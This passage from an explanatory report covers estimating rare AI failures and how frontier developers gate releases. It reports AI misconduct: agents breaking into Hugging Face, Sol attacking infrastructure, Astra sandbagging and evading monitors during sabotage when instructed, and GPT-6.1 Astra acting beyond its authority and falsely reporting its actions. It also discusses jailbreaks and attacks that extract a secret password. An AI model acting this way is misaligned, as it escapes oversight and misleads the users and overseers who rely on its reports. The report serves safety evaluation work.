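Most of these results use calculated probabilities of a particular sentence or word. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. The forecasts also predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query worked more than half the time but some later query did.

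The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, or three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that is only a little farther on a logarithmic chart. They may be right, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and they checked at most three. Generating enough queries to check the rest would be too expensive.

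### Forecasts that run high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, trace the sources of this method's errors. They first find that a line fitted through ten noisy points overshoots on average, even if the scores follow the assumed pattern perfectly. This is reassuring, because the error overstates the risk. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the predicted score is about right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. In the invented example, this would mean forecasting about 23% for the worst query when the true figure is 10%. The overshoot grows as the forecast extends further beyond the test, as Jones and colleagues also noticed in some of their experiments.

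The overshoot can't protect against a kind of query that is missing from the test altogether. Suppose a fraction ε of queries belongs to some unusual and much more dangerous type. The chance that m test queries include none of them while n deployment queries include at least one is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε)).

If one query in 10,000 is of this dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries will include none of them 90% of the time. A deployment of 100,000 queries will almost certainly include some, and about ten on average. When the test misses them, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so the line fitted to those scores doesn't account for the dangerous ones. The forecast will be too low by an amount that nobody can calculate from the test.

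A developer might treat the forecasts as noisy but slightly cautious on the evidence of Jones and colleagues alone. But Schwarzer and Niekum show that this caution depends on the test having sampled every important type of query, which a good fit to the test data can't confirm.

As a remedy, they also propose training the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In their main experiment, they instructed a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised to extract the password. Each forecast for 891 prompts was based on 44 others, which often included no optimised attacks. The proposed training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction, separately or together, reduced it less than 20-fold. The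 proposed training made the password about as hard to extract as ordinary safety training did, and it changed the model's other behaviour much less.

A model can also become more predictable by failing more often, which happened with Schwarzer and Niekum's method until they blocked changes that would increase risk. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with. A more basic limitation is that the training data included the optimised attacks. The method can make a known type of failure easier to forecast, but there is no reason to expect it to help with types the developer hasn't thought of.

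### Making rare replies common

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model that often gives harmful replies. The tester samples replies from it and weights each harmful one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates how often the real model gives a harmful reply.

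Suppose a query has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, and the tester takes 1,000 samples from the altered model.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the real model | 6 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the altered model | 30% | 10% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Expected number in 1,000 samples | 300 | 100 |
| Sum of weights | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Getting the same precision by sampling from the real model would take about 5.6 million replies, and a sample of 1,000 of its replies would contain no failures 90% of the time.

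The method depends on the altered model giving every harmful reply that the real model might give. If the altered model wrote reply B only once in 100,000 samples, the tester would almost certainly never see B. The estimate would be 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

Statisticians have used importance sampling for decades, but its application to rare outputs of language models goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied models that always choose the most likely next token, so only the prompts were random. According to Pernice and Aranguri, Wu and Hilton estimated how often prompts from a precisely specified distribution would produce one particular token, and importance sampling did best among the methods they compared.

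Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models, and took the most likely reply to each. Four of the models complied with at most 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply was 17.9% for the safest model, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% for the weakest.

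The altered model is the real model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse less. If the vector changes the model too much, the altered model produces text that the real model would hardly ever write, and a few samples with large weights dominate the estimate. To keep the altered model close to the real one, the method blends the two models' token probabilities or uses the altered model for only the first part of the reply. An automatic search chooses the settings.

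The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The saving is far smaller than in the two-reply example because real replies take countless forms and their weights vary much more. The saving was largest for the rarest behaviours, which is encouraging for estimating even rarer failures. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, though the tests used only 20 questions for each.

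### Two alternatives to plain importance sampling

Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* uses a trend line instead of the weights. A rollout is one complete sampled reply. The method mixes the model Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with a copy altered to no longer refuse requests. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises. If mixtures with 50%, 60% and 70% of the original model comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the original model. If the slope were 10% steeper beyond 70%, the rate would be half that.

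The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts applies to ranking prompts by risk. Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful prompts and kept those on which the model never complied in 100 attempts. They then tested how well each method separated prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never did. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many rollouts. Such a ranking is useful for deciding what to fix, but the test doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate enough for a numerical gate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested used the unrestricted copy as the altered model and lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

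*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies a technique that physicists and chemists use to study rare events. The paper tests a tiny model that writes children's stories, and the rare event is a story that is very hard to read. A program takes a story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. The program repeats these steps many times, varying how strongly the rule favours difficulty, and then corrects for the rule's effect to estimate how often the model would write such stories without it. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study stories with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

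Nobody can check that figure by counting. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly 100%, and they claim only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Readability also suits the method unusually well because it varies smoothly, which lets the program move towards harder text a little at a time. An agent either deletes the database or doesn't, so a tester would first have to invent a score for how close it came to doing so.

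### What the methods could contribute to a gate

| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs | Reported gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test | An upper bound on the failure rate | Replies to realistic queries | None; about 3/p runs | Length |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Risk from the worst of many queries | An elicitation probability for each test query | Reach of up to 1,000 times the test | Types of query missing from the test |
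| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Failure rate on one query | The model's weights and an altered version | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Harmful replies that the altered version rarely gives |
| Trend line between models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Failure rate on one query, tested mainly as a ranking | Token probabilities from both versions | Up to 30 times fewer samples | The trend may bend |
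| Biased search (Dorman and colleagues) | Frequency of extreme replies to one prompt | Many replies and a score that varies smoothly | Estimates down to one in a hundred trillion | Hard to verify; tried only on a tiny model |

Extreme-value forecasting needs the elicitation probabilities of many queries, which importance sampling can estimate with less compute. Jones and colleagues suggested combining the methods, and Angell and colleagues tried a version of this. They wrote 25 rewordings of each harmful request, estimated the risk of all 7,725 rewordings, and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the 70% group was little more than twice the size of the 30% group, so this was much easier than forecasting for 1,000 times as many queries.

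None of these methods can yet replace the upper confidence bound that a gate requires. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Importance sampling has a standard error, but it covers only random sampling variation, not the replies that the altered model fails to produce. For now, the estimates give better grounds for blocking a release than for approving one. A forecast that some query in the first million will elicit the failure half the time is a good reason to look for that query and fix the model, whereas a low forecast may only mean that the test missed such a query.

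The estimation is harder for agents. The experiments with Claude, Llama and Qwen all use single replies, and Angell and colleagues tested no models that reason at length before answering. In a longer task, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the real model is half as likely as the altered one to take each of 200 steps, the run's weight is about 10⁻⁶⁰. Small differences between runs then produce very large differences in weight, so one or two runs can determine the whole estimate.

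### Queries and failures outside the test

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest building the test from past traffic or a small public trial, which is sensible for an established product but can't cover new uses. Even small differences in wording can matter. In the experiment with 25 rewordings, a language model paraphrased each request without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

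The average elicitation probability across queries can depend almost entirely on a few of them. If one wording in 1,000 elicits the failure 10% of the time and the rest do so once in a million, the average is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the typical probability. A test with 300 wordings would miss the dangerous one 74% of the time. If a model recognises tests, its elicitation probabilities may also be lower in testing than in real use.

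The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' study wrote all their queries in advance, so they couldn't learn from refusals the way real attackers do. Repeating a query also helps an attacker, since a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. In its forecast, the developer has to count attempts rather than users, and it can't treat those attempts as random draws once people share a query that works.

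All of these methods also require someone to define the failure first. Jones and colleagues chose their key words in advance, and Angell and colleagues built an altered model for each type of bad behaviour. If nobody thinks of a failure, nobody can estimate its elicitation probability or build an altered model that shows it. Li and colleagues' bound on unseen kinds of failure addresses this gap, but it requires long tests.

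### Judges that err more often than the model

A judge that misses failures makes a model look safer than it is. But when failures are very rare, false alarms become the larger problem, even if the judge is nearly always right.

Suppose one output in a million is a true failure, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Ten million outputs contain 10 failures, and the judge flags those 10 along with about 10,000 harmless outputs, so about 99.9% of the flags are false. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would put the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times too high. With this judge, even a perfect model would have only a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test of 2,995 runs.

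Subtracting the expected number of false flags would work only if the developer knew the judge's false-flag rate almost exactly. Measuring a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about a billion outputs known to be harmless, and that standard error would still be as large as the failure rate itself.

Importance sampling has a similar problem. In the example with replies A and B, 60% of the altered model's replies are harmless. Each of these has a weight of about 1.7, because the real model is more likely to give it, while the harmful replies have weights below 0.001. A single false flag on a harmless reply would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 18 in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would cause this in about 45% of tests. Testers can guard against it by having a person read the flagged replies with the largest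 weights first.

False flags could also inflate the finding that safe models eventually comply. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model had never complied. The judge that Angell and colleagues used must have had a lower error rate on at least one model, for which it flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of requests. If all those flags were false, its error rate on that model would have been about 1 in 50,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that its judge doesn't recognise.

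Human review helps a great deal with false alarms. At one minute each, a person could read the 10,010 flags in about four working weeks. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, 100 of them will remain alongside the 10 real failures, so a second person should check whatever the first confirms. Reading flags doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. To estimate how often the judge misses failures, the developer can mix known ones into the test. If the developer adds 59 and the judge catches them all, its miss rate on failures of that type is below 5% with 95% confidence.

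An even better option is to define failures so that an ordinary program can detect them. For example, a program can check a payment log to see whether an agent spent more than its limit, or a file system to see whether the agent deleted a protected folder, whereas deciding whether a reply contains dangerous advice takes judgement. Such checks can be wrong too, but a developer can inspect and correct a few lines of code much more easily than a language model's verdicts.

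## Capability thresholds and numerical risk limits at frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models base release decisions primarily on what a model can do, and rarely on an estimate of how often it will fail. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. A risk threshold, like the aviation limits, limits the probability of a stated harm, whatever the model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds.

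### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model's capability in one of these areas is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

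Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third applies when a company relies so heavily on AI systems that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. The fourth concerns the automation of research, above all AI research.

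The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

| Developer | What a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
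| Anthropic | A set of planned safeguards for each threshold, and a more ambitious standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Stronger security for the model, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't set a permitted failure rate for their safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that, for example, small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's reviewers must find the safety case adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't give a level of assurance.

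The numbers that do appear describe capabilities. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. By Anthropic's arithmetic, if the resources and methods behind AI normally improve ninefold in a year, doubled progress means an 81-fold improvement in the same time.

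Anthropic describes the safety of its models mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If these phrases mean 1% and 70%, there is a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards would not contain it. If they mean 10% and 55%, the chance is 4.5%, which is 15 times higher. Both readings are reasonable, and a gate can't be strict if it is unclear which one applies.

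### Recognising that a model has crossed a threshold

Capability thresholds have become harder to check as models improve, although they are supposed to be easier to check than risks. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research that applied at the time, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Its first policy had called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

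A developer that underestimates a model may never switch on its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

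If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This is similar to the decision rule for a reliability gate, because the burden of proof is on the developer. But OpenAI's rule helps only with models that somebody suspects of being dangerous.

The people who make these judgements also work for the company whose product is at stake. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that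 METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the designation, the first of its kind. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

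OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In case the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

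A few successes like these are enough to establish a capability, but showing that safeguards work on every attempt takes far more evidence. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra had to cover both the danger that people would use the model for attacks and the danger that it would take harmful unauthorised actions.

**Misuse.** In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still complied with about one request in 12. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and almost always against Sol.

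Besides the model's refusals, classifiers check conversations, and staff look for abuse afterwards and can act against the people responsible. If the classifiers stopped a hypothetical 99% of what the model lets through, about 1 attempt in 1,200 would succeed, and someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. The real risk could be lower, because staff may block an account long before its thousandth attempt, or higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers. A gate would need the success rate of all these safeguards together, which OpenAI did not give.

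**Unauthorised actions.** OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

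*Path to Astra* doesn't report how many tests produced these zeros, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate. The result is still good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, since chance can't explain a fall from 56% to zero in a test of any reasonable size.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, reports less favourable findings. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to, Astra could underperform undetected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to hide. But the monitors are the backup if Astra's good behaviour fails, and they are probably weakest against a model that is trying to deceive them, which would mean the two safeguards are not independent.

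### Restricting access and slowing development

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most dangerous abilities. People who defend computer systems would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a model with stricter limits, which would refuse even more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

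This is a staged release much like Waymo's, but the stages differ in what the system may do as well as how many people use it. It reduces access to the most dangerous abilities while evidence about the safeguards accumulates. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might pause legitimate work by mistake. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may then have to review the action before the task continues, so the safeguard partly depends on a user who probably wants the task finished.

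The Critical level also applies during development, before anyone outside the company can use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and send anything suspicious for more thorough automated investigation.

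OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which is a long time for a model that can break into other systems. Strict isolation from the internet has to limit the damage in the meantime. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a substantial expense.

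OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company cites the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as a case in which it needed more time to meet its standards. But OpenAI has not published a numerical threshold for either review.

### Setting a limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argue that developers should decide how much risk is too much before they choose capability thresholds. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack above a certain size. They consider such limits more principled because they refer directly to the harm that people want to avoid, rather than to capabilities that might lead to it.

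"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that developers use risk thresholds to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. It doesn't recommend relying mainly on risk estimates when deciding whether to release a model, because those estimates are still too unreliable, but they could play a more direct role if they improved. The paper also argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

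These risks are hard to estimate, as deliberate misuse shows. The estimate depends on how many people would try to cause the harm, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help, and how often a plan with that help would succeed. If each of these four could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Some of the errors would normally cancel, and an error of about a factor of nine would be more typical if they were independent. There are few past catastrophes to check the estimates against, and attackers change their methods in response to the safeguards.

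Given these errors, using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds is sensible. But outsiders can check the reasoning only if the developer publishes the risk limit it started from, and none of the three companies does. For example, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's Critical level, with the safeguards it triggers, corresponds to a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm per year.

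### From a yearly limit to a failure rate

Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a severe incident that would not have happened otherwise. People run the model 10 billion times a year, and in 10,000 of those runs someone is seriously trying to cause such an incident. A failure is a run in which the model gives that person the help they want. Safeguards outside the model catch 99% of failures. Each failure that gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an incident.

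The permitted failure rate follows from the formula used earlier, p = B / (N × S × (1 − c)), where S is now the expected number of incidents per uncaught failure:

p = 0.001 / (10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01) = 1 in 10 million runs.

This allows 1,000 failures a year. Only 10,000 runs involve a serious attempt, so the model may fail in one attempt in 10. The table compares this model with a more capable one whose help is ten times as likely to lead to an incident.

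| | Earlier model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an uncaught failure leads to an incident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Permitted failures a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Permitted failure rate per run | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Permitted failure rate per serious attempt | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Zero-failure test on serious attempts, 95% confidence | 29 attempts | 299 attempts |

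A model that refused 91.5% of serious attempts would meet the limit in the first column but miss the one in the second by a wide margin. Whether it passes therefore depends on the chance that its help leads to an incident, which nobody can measure well. The refusal rate is much easier to measure and takes only a few hundred realistic attempts to test.

Those attempts would have to resemble the ones that real attackers make. If attackers shared a prompt that always worked on the model, all 10,000 attempts would produce failures. The yearly risk from the earlier model would rise to 1 in 100, ten times the limit, even though the model had passed its test. A developer using such a limit would need to keep searching for new jailbreaks after release.

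Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one way to measure such a search. The company wanted an internal method that would find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September 2026 for its biological weapons safeguards, and declared the goal met in October. This is a useful measure of how hard Anthropic looks for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many are left.

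### What the law asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer than the companies' own frameworks to requiring an explicit rule. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must explain and justify how it decides whether each severe risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The signatory must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

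The code requires most parts of a gate but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could adopt a yearly probability like the one in the example or define its tiers by capability alone.

OpenAI did mostly the latter. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the code and a similar California law. The document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's own framework. It defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, and the highest is almost identical to the Critical level. Similar tiers cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

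OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of these harms, except for harmful manipulation, where its methods are still at an early stage. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the sections on accepting risk don't specify an unacceptable probability. Instead, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This approach is defensible when the evidence is as mixed as it was for Astra, but a regulator would find it very hard to show that the company had broken its own rule.

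METR (2025) published an adaptable template for developers, drawn mainly from the code's chapter on safety and security. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could probably satisfy many of the procedural requirements while taking risks that METR would consider too high.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

The frameworks have also become looser in one important way. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

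Version 3.0, released in February, no longer contains that general requirement to wait (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until there is a strong argument for the model's safety. A later revision clarified that Anthropic also remains free to pause in other situations.

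Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

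OpenAI's framework has had a narrower clause since April 2025. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

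OpenAI's conditions matter because staying more protective than a careless competitor is a weak requirement by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and the competitor's stopped 80%, OpenAI could lower its own to 81% and still be more protective, but 19 times as many harmful requests would get through. Whether that reduction was acceptable would then depend on how OpenAI judged the overall risk.

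The developers' argument is strongest for misuse. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm. In the formula, a competitor's release can reduce the extra harm from helping an attacker. The argument is much weaker for accidents and unauthorised actions, because a competitor's release does not change the harm from a developer's own agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, weaker safeguards at another company would not have reduced the harm. A framework could therefore allow adjustment for misuse and keep fixed requirements for everything else.

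Comparisons with competitors have another problem when every developer makes them. If each of ten companies adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe a year, the total is almost 5%. Each can correctly say that stopping alone would remove only about a tenth of the risk, and all ten may continue even though none would accept the total. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The company must also publish its analysis of competitors and describe what it has done to raise awareness of the risk and encourage regulation.

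Critics doubt that this adequately replaces a pledge. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed the new policy among reasons to question what Anthropic stands for, complaining that it abandons the commitment to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Claude Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice for other reasons.

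Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. But they don't answer Calvin's point, because a pledge is most useful when a company would otherwise choose differently. A gate that the developer can waive when it becomes too expensive gives outsiders less assurance than one it can't waive.

### Delays and proposals for shared rules

Both companies have slowed down since February, though no rule clearly required it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

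Anthropic may also have taken a more formal step under its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. Amodei has proposed that companies assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or deploying it internally, and that regulators be able to block models whose risks are unacceptable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders for shared capability limits. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can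 still monitor the model. Shared limits would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses, since a careful company would no longer fall behind by waiting. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them.

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published its own models' scores as a start, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without its score approaching the limit, unless other tests detected the change.

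## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had intended the model to handle more complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its authority and misreported its own work. It didn't withhold the model for being too capable, since less than four weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. An unauthorised action counts as a failure even when the final result is right. The decision therefore resembles a reliability gate more than a capability threshold, although OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a failure rate or a pass mark.

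### Unauthorised actions and false reports

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessors and was better at multi-step tasks that it had to do alone, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI also saw less "laziness", its term for a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

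GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Journal's account of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and at times it used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always truthful about which actions it had taken. OpenAI calls this deception, but a false report that a backup was made puts the user in the same danger whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

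These two failures make each other worse, because a truthful report lets the user repair the damage. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of runs and admits it in 90% of those cases. One run in 1,000 then involves an unauthorised action that nobody knows about. If the agent exceeds its authority twice as often and hides it twice as often, the figure rises to 4 in 1,000. A developer that sets separate limits for scope and honesty could therefore pass a model that is only a little worse on each but much worse overall.

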